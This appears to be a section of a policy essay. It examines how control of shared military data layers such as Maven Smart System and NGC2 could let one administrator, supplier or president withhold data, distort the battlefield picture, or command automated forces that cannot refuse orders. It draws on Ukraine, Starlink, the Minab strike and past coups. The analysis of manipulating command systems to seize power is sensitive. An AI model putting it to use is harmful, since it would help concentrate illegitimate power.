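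### Withholding: the 2025 pause in intelligence for Ukraine

In early March 2025 the United States cut off much of the intelligence it had been giving Ukraine. Ukrainian forces used American data to aim long-range rockets, among other things. Presidents Trump and Zelensky had argued on camera at the White House on 28 February, and Washington suspended military aid three days later. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the pause also covered intelligence.

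By 7 March the pause had extended to commercial satellite imagery. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service for sharing imagery the government has bought. The satellites kept working, and other users kept their access. Suspending an account is an ordinary administrative act, and the layer's administrator could suspend the accounts of a battery or a whole command in the same way.

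Ukraine still had some intelligence during the pause. Accounts differed on how complete the pause was, but some officials said Washington still passed on warnings of incoming missiles. This would fit the aim of pushing Kyiv towards negotiations without leaving its cities undefended. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose with a piece of wood to get its attention. France kept sharing intelligence because it had its own sources. Ukrainian crews kept flying drones over the front, and the video went straight to Ukrainian screens.

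Ukraine could also still attack. The night before talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, it launched its largest drone attack on Moscow up to then, and the Russian defence ministry said it had shot down 337 drones across Russia. Planners can choose a refinery or an airfield days ahead, so such an attack needs less fresh intelligence than a rocket strike on a moving column. Washington lifted the pause on the day of the talks, after Ukraine accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire.

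The military harm from the pause is hard to measure. During the same days, Russian troops recaptured much of the territory that Ukraine had held in Russia's Kursk region, and some Ukrainian officers blamed the pause. But the Ukrainian position there was already deteriorating. Russian drones had been attacking its main supply road for weeks, and Russian soldiers had surprised the defenders by crawling through a gas pipeline. Six days is also too short to show how well Ukraine would have coped with a permanent cutoff.

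The pause shows that one government could deprive another country's army of useful data within days, without the cooperation of anyone in that army. Ukraine's army kept fighting because it had its own sensors, weapons and commanders, and allies who could supply some of the missing data. A battery that received all its battlefield information through MSS would be in a weaker position.

### The disputed accounts of Starlink

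In 2022 Elon Musk's private company SpaceX had a similar power over Ukrainian forces, which relied heavily on its satellite internet service, Starlink. SpaceX can switch Starlink coverage on or off by area. Two accounts describe how Musk used that power, but both are disputed.

In the better-known account, Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally stated that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had thought coverage extended to Crimea, but it did not.

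The other account concerns an actual shutdown. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection. Drones watching Russian troops lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround the town of Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong.

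By Musk's account of the Crimean case, he declined to extend a service, as any supplier may, whereas in Kherson he reportedly interrupted a battle in progress. The difference matters for judging Musk, but either account, if accurate, supports the point that one person outside the chain of command could decide where an army had communications. The effect in Kherson was again limited, since Ukraine retook the city that November.

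The sea drones also suggest that machines may be more vulnerable to withholding than people. A tank crew that loses its radio can still drive to the nearest headquarters and ask for orders, but a drone that needs a remote pilot can do little once the link fails. More autonomous drones would need the link less, but they might still depend on the layer for targets.

### When withholding is enough

The holder of the layer can alone disable any function that has no substitute for the layer, at least until someone restores the service. Restoring it could take hours if a rogue technician has locked everyone out and the people who run the servers are loyal, or much longer if the lockout is a president's policy.

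The holder of the layer would still need a force to seize a state, but disabling the rest of the military could make a small one sufficient. Suppose plotters command ten drones and loyal officers command the other 90. In an open fight the plotters would probably lose. If none of the 90 can fly without the layer, and the holder cuts them off for one night, the plotters face no drones. In most coups, plotters have to persuade the rest of the army to stand aside, whereas here changing an access setting would keep the loyal drones out of the fight. Loyal soldiers with rifles and a telephone could still resist, so the danger depends on how much of the force can work without the layer and whether its members have practised doing so.

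### Shaping what others see: the strike at Minab

Changing one sensor's variance can move a target on the map, as the earlier calculation showed, but there is no public record of an administrator doing this in a war. The closest real case is an accident, the American strike on a school in Minab that had once belonged to a military base. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, somewhat fewer than other estimates.

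The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still marked the school as a military target when it reached Central Command. But satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and made a note of them. The note had no effect because the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

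Some people at Central Command expected MSS to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), the Ukrainian outlet Focus's summary of Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation. The staff may have assumed that because MSS combines so many sources, it also checked them against each other. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for detecting flaws in intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

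CNN's sources place more of the blame on commanders. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the alerts appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Both accounts could be true, since junior staff may have trusted MSS to catch an error that other software had already flagged to their superiors. Both rest on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

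The entry was wrong before it reached MSS, and the note that could have corrected it was in a tool that nobody had connected to the target database. Data sharing was therefore not at fault, and more integration might have saved the school. The case is poor evidence that a shared picture is dangerous in itself, and critics who cite it that way are wrong about the cause.

This case is better evidence of what people do with a picture once they have it. Anyone who relied on MSS alone would have seen the same mistake as everyone else. The people most likely to check other sources had mostly gone. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Калинин, and nobody from the team checked the site before the strike.

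It is unclear how far the software itself pointed to the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

### What the repairs add to the holder's power

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to MSS. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that the software now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The software still cannot correct the official databases.

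These changes should prevent some accidents, but they also give an administrator more to misuse. In February some of the staff relied on an alarm that did not exist. They now have one, and whoever sets its sensitivity influences which warnings they see. An administrator could stop the software from flagging a particular site without changing the database. In a system without activity logs, such as the NGC2 prototype in September 2025, investigators might never find out who had done it.

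People other than the holder of the layer can also restrict what a force sees. Cohen's sources say that during the war the Pentagon and Central Command used classification to limit access to basic planning details that the services had normally shared. One source complained that leaders do this only if they are "bizarrely paranoid that we won't follow your orders". The complaint resembles Talmadge's description of rulers who keep their officers apart, although a leader can also have ordinary reasons to fear leaks.

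An administration can also pressure independent sources. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites on its own initiative, and its findings contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. After Minab, nobody asked the agency for the in-depth review that usually follows a noteworthy strike, and by early July 2026 it had not begun one. Cohen's sources call this damage control, while a US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the review. Whatever the reason, a president who can discourage other agencies from checking has less need to tamper with the software.

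Control of the layer is enough to deceive the people who act on its picture when they have no other source, or no time to consult one. Someone hunting opponents of a new regime might be able to deceive a pilot on a night mission, who has no way to know who lives in a particular house. A plotter in the capital has a harder task, because the soldiers he sends to the parliament know what the building is, whatever the map calls it. He would gain more by deceiving them about other soldiers, for example by falsely showing that the garrisons outside the city have already changed sides.

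### Singh's account of how coups succeed

Such a deception could work because of how officers choose sides. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game, in which officers try to join the side they expect to win. Singh argues against two common ideas, that a coup is a battle won by the side with more firepower and that it is an election inside the army won by the more popular side. The book draws on long interviews with participants in Ghana's coups and on data about coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000.

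A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 points and being on the side he prefers at 2 points. He prefers the government, and believes the plotters will win with probability *q*. Joining them is worth 10*q*, and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 2. He joins if

10*q* > 12 − 10*q*, or *q* > 0.6

A colleague who prefers the plotters joins if *q* is above 0.4. If both start with *q* at 0.3, both stay loyal. If a convincing announcement then raises *q* to 0.7, both join, even though one still wants the coup to succeed and the other still wants it to fail. A convincing denial would make both loyal again.

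Singh says plotters are "making a fact" when they present their victory as already certain. Generals can do this in a meeting, but middle-ranking officers usually cannot speak to the whole army, so they need a broadcasting station. Unlike a private order, a broadcast also lets everyone who hears it know that the others have heard it.

If Singh is right, a command network helps plotters mainly by changing what officers expect each other to do, since orders can't physically force anyone to obey. The layer could also change these expectations, as the hacked advice system does in Forethought's scenario, because an officer looking at the shared map knows that other headquarters see the same one.

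### Berlin, July 1944

The plotters against Hitler had access to a working command network and a plan that soldiers already knew. Operation Valkyrie was an approved plan to suppress unrest in Germany using the Replacement Army, which trained recruits there. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, that army's chief of staff, and his allies had adapted the plan for a coup. Troops would seize government buildings and arrest Nazi officials, believing they were protecting the state.

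Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia at about 12:40 on 20 July, but Hitler survived. General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's head of signals and a member of the plot, was supposed to cut off the headquarters' communications but managed only a partial and temporary shutdown. The plotters in Berlin, unsure what had happened, waited until about four o'clock to send most of their orders.

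By then Hitler's staff could respond, and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, telephoned and cabled commanders that Hitler was alive and that they should ignore the orders from Berlin. Commanders across Germany received contradictory orders through military channels within a few hours. Many delayed or telephoned for confirmation. In Vienna, officers who believed the Berlin orders detained party and SS leaders. In Paris, where the military governor was part of the plot, troops arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and security service, then released them that night.

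In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion had begun to seal off the government quarter on the plotters' orders. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put Remer on the telephone with Hitler. Remer recognised Hitler's voice and turned his battalion against the plot. Stauffenberg died shortly after midnight.

Orders that looked valid moved troops for several hours, even though most of the soldiers had never agreed to a coup. This supports the view that control of a command channel matters. But recipients could hesitate and ask questions, and the plotters had failed to withhold communications from Hitler's headquarters, which still had lines of its own. That failure undid much of their power to command. Hitler's survival makes the case hard to interpret, though. If the bomb had killed him, Keitel would have had far less to say, and the same orders through the same network might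 have succeeded.

### Algiers, April 1961

In Algeria the plotters started from a stronger position. On the night of 21 April 1961, paratroopers under a group of generals opposed to Algerian independence seized Algiers, detained the commander-in-chief and took the radio station. Their leader, Maurice Challe, had himself been commander-in-chief in Algeria until the previous year, and many officers there respected him.

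Most of the French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts. On 23 April President Charles de Gaulle, in uniform, spoke on television and radio and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on their own transistor radios, which the generals did not control. Many refused to obey officers who had joined the coup, some obstructed them, and a few detained them. Pilots had flown transport aircraft to France, out of the plotters' reach. The coup collapsed within days, and Challe surrendered.

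The speech may get too much credit. Several senior commanders had refused to join or kept wavering before de Gaulle spoke, so the coup was already in difficulty. But the speech gave each conscript reason to think that the others would refuse too. In Singh's terms, de Gaulle lowered everyone's *q* at once, through a channel that bypassed every officer between him and the soldiers.

### Turkey, July 2016

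The Turkish plotters also used the army's own channels. On the evening of 15 July 2016 they seized the general staff headquarters in Ankara, captured its chief, Hulusi Akar, and sent a martial-law directive over the military's message system. They closed bridges in Istanbul and forced a presenter on state television to read their statement. They also coordinated through a WhatsApp group.

Opponents of the coup could still reach the public. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called on people to go into the streets in a video call to a private television channel, whose presenter held her phone up to the camera. The commander of the First Army in Istanbul said publicly that only a small group was involved. Crowds surrounded soldiers, many of whom surrendered by morning. Some soldiers later said they had thought they were on an exercise. The general staff said that 8,651 military personnel, about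 1.5 percent of the armed forces, had taken part.

The plotters had started hours early because the intelligence service had received a tip, and the early start probably hurt them. Still, a directive from the real headquarters did not persuade the rest of the army to join, because officers soon had strong evidence that the coup was failing.

The legitimate commanders could not stop the plotters just by giving orders either. Before his capture, Akar had ordered military aircraft to stay on the ground. Pilots who supported the coup took off anyway, and some bombed the parliament. About 250 people died that night, not counting plotters. On both sides, an order's formal validity thus mattered less than whether the recipient was willing to carry it out.

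All three coups failed, so they cannot show how often plotters who control a command network fail. About half of all coup attempts succeed, and in many of those the plotters made their victory look certain before anyone could contradict them. The three cases show that controlling the network is not enough when recipients can doubt an order and the government can still reach them. With human recipients, the layer is enough to start a coup, but to win, its holder would also have to keep the government's denials from arriving in time.

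### The step that disappears

An order to a human crew passes through four steps:

1. The order arrives.
2. The crew checks that it looks genuine.
3. The crew considers whether it is right, what others will do and who is likely to win, and decides whether to obey.
4. The crew carries it out.

If the effector is fully automated and its designers gave it no way to refuse, step 3 disappears. The machine still receives the order, checks the order's credentials and acts. Remer stopped at step 3 when he agreed to speak to Hitler, the conscripts when they listened to de Gaulle, and the Turkish soldiers when they surrendered to the crowds. Singh's theory is also about step 3, because *q* is a belief about other people, and a drone that only follows instructions has no such belief to change.

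To issue a counter-order, De Gaulle needed only a transmitter and soldiers with radios. To stop an automated force, he would also have needed a connection to the machines and credentials they accepted. German commanders who received contradictory orders in 1944 could telephone to find out who was still alive, but a drone would follow a rule, such as obeying the most recent order or the highest-ranking sender. If the layer applies that rule, the layer's administrator can change the rule. If the drone checks signatures itself, with keys that the administrator cannot replace, the layer's holder may be unable to command it at all.

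Control of the layer could therefore be enough to command an automated force without such checks, though not necessarily to govern. Technicians would still have to arm and maintain the drones unless machines had replaced them too, and a new ruler would need police, judges, officials and tax collectors to comply. These people would still try to guess who was going to win, but they would know that nobody could persuade the drones to change sides. That could make the plotters' victory seem certain much sooner than a radio announcement would, and give people less reason to wait and see.

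No observed case tests any of this. Every tank and aircraft in the three coups had a human crew, and the drones that Ukraine launched in 2025 belonged to an army whose members wanted to use them. The history supports the claim that hesitation in step 3 has stopped coups, but it is an inference that a coup would succeed without that hesitation. Success would depend on how much of the force is automated and whether the holder of the layer can reach all of it.

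## Whether there is one layer, and who controls it

Someone who captured the Maven Smart System (MSS) today would not control the whole US military, because the services and commands still run many systems of their own. The Pentagon is spending heavily to connect them. How much someone could reach by controlling the layer depends on how far these systems have been connected, and on whether one person or office has all the administrative powers over the connected systems.

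### Separate systems in 2025

The most thorough evidence of fragmentation comes from GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit that took more than two years. GAO interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands, which each run operations in one region or field, such as transport. It found that the Pentagon, which had requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 for fiscal 2025, still had no framework to guide this spending or measure progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2.

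Eight of the commands had their own large data-sharing projects. Indo-Pacific Command had the Joint Fires Network for planning strikes, Transportation Command had a logistics dashboard, and European Command had a system for sharing data with allies. The army, navy, air force and Missile Defense Agency each ran a separate programme. Nuclear forces had their own command system, which connects them to the president. Operations centres still relied largely on what GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis, in which people read data from one system and type it into another.

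The Pentagon had also lowered its ambitions. It first described the goal as connecting every sensor to every weapon, but a senior air force official told GAO that people now largely see this as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) said no single data repository or integration layer would cover the whole department. The office planned to connect data that stays in separate systems, much like the design that leaves data with its owners.

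The obstacles GAO lists limit what any one administrator can reach, which matters to someone who worries about coups. Intelligence agencies often do not share their data with the wider department. Services can classify information but have no authority to move it between classification levels. Contractors use proprietary interfaces that other companies' software cannot easily read. GAO wants the Pentagon to deal with these problems, which is sensible advice for fighting a war. But the obstacles are a poor safeguard against a seizure of power. They were not put there to prevent one, so nobody has a reason to object on those grounds when an official removes them.

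Some of the merging had already begun by the time of the audit. In one experiment, the CDAO joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. Some commands then adopted the tool. An October 2024 requirements document lists 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, including managing authorities such as the rules of engagement. The Pentagon holds that commanders, not software, set those rules. But if software records and applies them, its administrator may be able to change what a user is allowed to do without any commander changing a rule.

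### What changed in 2026

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a program of record, which would give it a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls this "as permanent a position as a program can get". Feinberg also asked for a plan that would consider putting all CJADC2 work, including MSS, under one office. He set an end-of-September deadline for the transition, but it is unclear whether the department met it.

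The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the programme that pays for this kind of command software. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*, it then asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS. It plans to request over $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. Congress can cut these requests. Officials wrote that they wanted to bring command software together on "a single pane of glass".

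CSIS gives a combined figure of $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network and describes them as complementary. The network has expanded beyond Indo-Pacific Command, and since October 2025 an air force office with a navy deputy has been turning it from a prototype into a permanent system for all the services (Blumenstein, *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*). MSS and the network therefore share a purpose and a budget request but have different administrators. The air force is also building its own battle network from roughly 50 programmes.

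MSS had a little over 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, as saying that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The war with Iran contributed to this growth. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that every combatant command was using the system by March 2026. But 100,000 people are less than 5 percent of the department's workforce, and the number of accounts does not measure how many weapons or depots take orders through MSS.

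In some places MSS is replacing older software. Two army units in Puerto Rico began moving to it from an earlier command-post system in June (Mission Command Center of Excellence, *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*, 2026). Since 1 October, anyone assigned to a broad set of Marine Corps commands can get an MSS account on each network they are cleared to use. The Marines also list six standard platforms, including MSS, that units should use before buying a separate tool (summarized in Semper Admin's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*). That rule makes it harder for a rival system to get started.

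People who follow the programme are less sure that the parts work together. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, several anonymous sources said the Pentagon had disclosed little about any progress beyond "fragmented deployments". A Pentagon official would not say whether all the commands could get the latest version. GAO's 2025 account is therefore out of date on the department's direction, but it is probably still right that much of the force runs on other systems.

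### One data layer for the army

The army has gone further than the department as a whole. NGC2, whose early security failings the leaked memo described, serves army divisions and the units below them. The army tried two versions in parallel. Anduril led one team at the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led another at the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

After ten months of trials the army chose a single common data layer for both. It put Anduril in charge of the layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, published on 22 June 2026. Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry move data between the battlefield and the cloud, and a smaller company, Raft, supplies registries and tools for converting data. Lockheed continues to adapt applications and hardware for the 25th Division, but on top of Anduril's layer. DefenseScoop's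 *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that an Anduril manager said in June that the company had started installing the layer there and hoped to finish by the end of the year.

The choice ended one of the few cases in which two parts of the US military had comparable layers from different suppliers. In the earlier illustration, splitting a force between two layers made it harder to capture the whole force but easier to capture half. A common layer therefore makes the state less safe if a plotter needs both divisions, but safer if one would be enough.

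NGC2 and MSS remain separate programmes run by different offices, but Palantir supplies software for both. A fault or hidden change in Palantir's platform that affected one might also affect the other, a risk that someone counting layers by name would miss.

### Who can change what

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a full list of who may change which settings in MSS. The table is based on Feinberg's memo, accounts of the contract and, where those leave gaps, inferences from how such software usually works.

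| Holder | Likely powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Writing updates and the shared data model | Needs the government to install its code, or access to do so |
| CDAO | Department-wide settings, accounts and applications | Answers to an under secretary |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Approving the system's security, or withdrawing approval | Answers to the defence secretary |
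| Combatant commander | Choosing who approves targets in the command | Has no authority over other commands |
| President | Instructing or replacing any of these officials | Needs the new officials to comply |
| Cloud host | Stopping the servers | Cannot easily give a valid order |
| Intruder | Whatever the stolen account allows | Somebody may notice |

Feinberg's memo put several of these powers in one place. The CDAO used to pay for MSS licences and manage the text-based functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the computer-vision models and did much of the administration. NGA also had the authorizing official, the person who accepts a system's security risks and lets it run. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Feinberg ordered the administration to move to the CDAO and the security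 approval to move to the directorate for research and engineering.

The CDAO belongs to that directorate, so the same under secretary, Emil Michael, is now responsible for both the office that runs MSS and the official who decides whether it is safe to run. Michael also led the replacement of Claude. Feinberg wanted "clear lines of accountability", and a single office makes it easier to know whom to blame for a failure. But NGA is an intelligence agency with its own director and its own reasons to protect its data, so under the old arrangement its staff might have noticed an improper change the CDAO wanted to make.

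It is unclear who owns MSS. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. A Marine Corps message quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) calls it a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform. The message also mentions data and interfaces, so perhaps the government owns those and Palantir owns the code. Other official statements fit Toh and Mullins's account better. Stanley, who heads the CDAO, has described MSS as Palantir's software-as-a-service product, and the Marine Corps has spoken of expanding its MSS licences.

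Operating the software may matter more to someone planning a coup than owning it. Anthropic could not see or change the copy of Claude on military systems. If contractors do operate MSS, some Palantir employees may be able to see and change the system, at least with the permission of the officials who supervise them. That would give Palantir much more practical power than Anthropic ever had and make its employees more useful to a plotter.

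The companies that run the servers also hold some of the power. Feinberg's memo refers to MSS's commercial cloud infrastructure. According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report by Toh and Ayoub (2026), the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in 2022. Mazol now wants Congress to fund government-owned, contractor-operated data centres because the department lacks secure computing power. These centres would make it harder for a company to cut off the armed forces in a war, but they would also leave fewer outsiders able to cut off a plotter.

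As MSS grows, intruders have more accounts they could steal. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year, 20,000 accounts would lead to two thefts a year on average, and 100,000 would lead to ten. Most stolen accounts would let the thief see data and do little else, so administrators' accounts matter far more. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a system assembled so quickly probably has many security flaws, but gave no examples.

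The spread of powers in the table offers some protection against a coup from below. A colonel who controlled one command's settings could not change them elsewhere, and a Palantir engineer could not make a general's order lawful. It offers less against a president, because the CDAO, the under secretary and the commanders all answer to the White House through the defence secretary. Only Palantir and the cloud hosts are outside that chain. Burger points out, as a reason for scrutiny, that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is very close to the vice president. This makes Palantir's independence a weak safeguard, though it does not show that the company would follow an unlawful order.

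### Renting or owning the layer

Toh and Mullins want the government to take back part of this power. In the Second World War, they write, officials dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s, governments outsourced more of the work and lost the skills to do it themselves. Governments expected competition to bring cheaper and faster innovation, but after the Cold War the industry shrank to a few dominant firms. Toh and Mullins see military AI as the latest stage of this shift. Because the armed forces mostly rent it, they have limited ability to inspect or control the models, algorithms and data flows behind decisions about whom to attack.

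Their remedy starts with rebuilding the government's capacity to develop, maintain and oversee the systems that turn raw data into a picture of the battlefield. The government would still buy commercial technology where that makes sense. They accept that this would cost more at first and be less efficient.

Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, makes a narrower version of the case. His company sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, so he has an interest in who gets such contracts. He is concerned about the ontology, whose definitions determine what counts as a threat or whether a unit is ready. He argues that vendors treat these definitions as their property and can change them without notice. An AI coding assistant tidying up a program might also inadvertently merge two categories whose difference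 mattered to commanders.

Suppose software treats a pattern of troop movements as routine because its makers set the threshold for a different adversary. An experienced analyst sees preparations for an attack, but she is not allowed to see the software's assumptions, so she cannot show the commander where they are wrong. Kamien proposes a board of officers, engineers and outside scholars that would approve every definition and record any changes. The defence act for fiscal 2026 created a body to set common definitions, but its work does not yet cover the main command platforms.

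An administrator could also misuse the layer by changing its definitions, for example by widening the category of hostile forces to include a loyal garrison, without changing a sensor, a weight or an access right. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the underlying problem "epistemic delegation", meaning that a private company helps produce the knowledge on which soldiers act, although the soldiers still make the decision.

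The Pentagon's case for licensing is mostly about speed. Stanley told an audience in September that the department had long been "standoffish" about renting software, and that a licence frees it from worrying about development. Defense One reports that the department can ask for improvements throughout the licence period, customise commercial models with its own data and build its own tools for special needs. The history of MSS partly supports him. Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS became so successful because it had very little structure, and she worries that the rules for a program of record may slow it down.

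Speed is a good reason to buy commercial software, but it does not require the supplier to own the definitions or the only copy of the code. A former senior defence official warned that if all other command software comes to run on Palantir's platform, the Pentagon would be locked in for a decade. GAO heard similar worries from several organisations in 2025. The Pentagon's argument against Anthropic, as Michael put it, was that no single private company should control the military's rules and policies. That argument also applies to Palantir, which would be much harder to replace in MSS than Claude was.

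Public ownership would mainly protect the state from its suppliers. It would do little to restrain a president, because the officials who took over the code would be the president's subordinates, and there would no longer be a company that could refuse or go to court. The democratic control that Toh and Mullins speak of restoring depends on who can inspect the software as well as who owns it. A government-owned system would be safer if congressional staff could examine its code and change records than if only the CDAO could. Congress could require the same access to a licensed system by law.

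### Use inside the United States

Plotters in Washington would care about the forces at home, so a system that covered the Pacific would be of little use to them. The main organisations responsible for those forces at home have adopted MSS.

US Northern Command defends the United States and its approaches. In August 2024 its commander, General Gregory Guillot, said the command would finish moving to MSS that autumn. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* quotes his hope that MSS would "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands". He wanted to share orders as well as data. The threat he described was foreign. Two weeks earlier, Chinese and Russian bombers had flown together near Alaska. In 2026 the command told DefenseScoop that it wanted to broaden its use of MSS for homeland defence.

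GAO says an AI tool at Northern Command helps users anticipate and respond to "destabilizing activities" in the command's area. The phrase could cover bombers, cyberattacks or riots. GAO does not suggest that the command has used the tool against domestic unrest.

National Guard units normally answer to their state's governor, but a president can call them into federal service, as Donald Trump did with California's in June 2025 over the governor's objection. The fiscal 2027 request would supply licences to organisations including the National Guard Bureau in Washington, which coordinates the Guard but does not command it. Stenson mentions a captain at the Bureau who teaches colleagues to use MSS with data ranging from the weather to troop locations.

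That division between governors and the president is one of the few in the American system that resembles counterbalancing. MSS does not remove it, since the power to federalise the Guard comes from statutes. But federal officials could use a shared system to see the location and readiness of each state's units, including units a governor might want to keep out of federal hands. A governor who refused to cooperate would still command those units but would have lost some of the advantage of knowing more about them than federal officials do.

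Some of the data in such systems may concern Americans. Toh and Ayoub write that Maven's sources have grown to include mobile phone locations and social media. They also report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought phone location data, and that much of the information military bodies buy may concern people in the United States, whose data the government would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Access to this data would make domestic surveillance easier if someone ordered it.

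This evidence shows that these organisations have adopted MSS, but not that anyone has used it to watch, target or police Americans. They have ordinary reasons to want it, such as air defence and hurricane relief. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids federal troops to enforce domestic law, although the Insurrection Act lets a president make exceptions. A president who did so would now have the software installed and staff trained to use it.

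### China, Ukraine and the allies

In China, the Information Support Force builds and runs the networks that connect the rest of the military. It reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. This force is one of three smaller forces that Xi set up to replace the Strategic Support Force, which he dissolved on 19 April 2024. The Strategic Support Force had combined space, cyber and communications units under one commander since the end of 2015.

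This arrangement mainly protects Beijing against its own officers. A regional commander who wanted to act against Beijing would depend on networks that belong to someone else, and splitting the old force left no general in charge of space, cyber and communications together. The new force, like other Chinese units, also has a political commissar who shares authority with its commander. State control of the networks gives suppliers little room to refuse. The arrangement does not protect against Xi himself, whose purges have reached the Commission. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the Commission's vice-chairmen. Outsiders know little about what targeting software the new force runs, so they cannot tell how far the force could direct weapons as well as carry messages.

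Ukraine's Delta is closer to MSS in purpose. It shows commanders a shared map of friendly and enemy forces, using reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people. After Russia's first invasion in 2014, volunteers began the work that became Delta, and the defence ministry's innovation centre later took over its development. The government formally adopted the system in February 2023.

Delta guards best against suppliers. Because the state runs it, no software company can withdraw its licence, whereas Washington could suspend Ukraine's accounts for satellite imagery in 2025. That protection is incomplete, because the 2023 decision also allowed Ukraine to host parts of Delta abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Ukraine also uses a good deal of private technology, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Palantir as an often controversial symbol of cooperation between technology companies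 and armed forces. Delta also constrains officers somewhat, because a civilian ministry develops it. A president has more influence over the system but cannot replace the defence minister alone, because Ukraine's parliament appoints the minister on the president's nomination.

Attackers have also targeted Delta, despite its public ownership. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending its users messages with malicious software disguised as a certificate update.

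Buyers of MSS make the opposite choice about suppliers. NATO bought a version for its military headquarters in 2025. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for MSS in November 2026. Both get a mature system without spending seven years on it, but they depend on an American company and on the American government's willingness to let it keep serving them.

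NATO's structure protects it against a single ruler. Its members lend it forces and can take them back, and most of its important decisions require all 32 governments to agree. Someone who controlled NATO's version of MSS could mislead its headquarters, but national commanders would still decide whether to fire.

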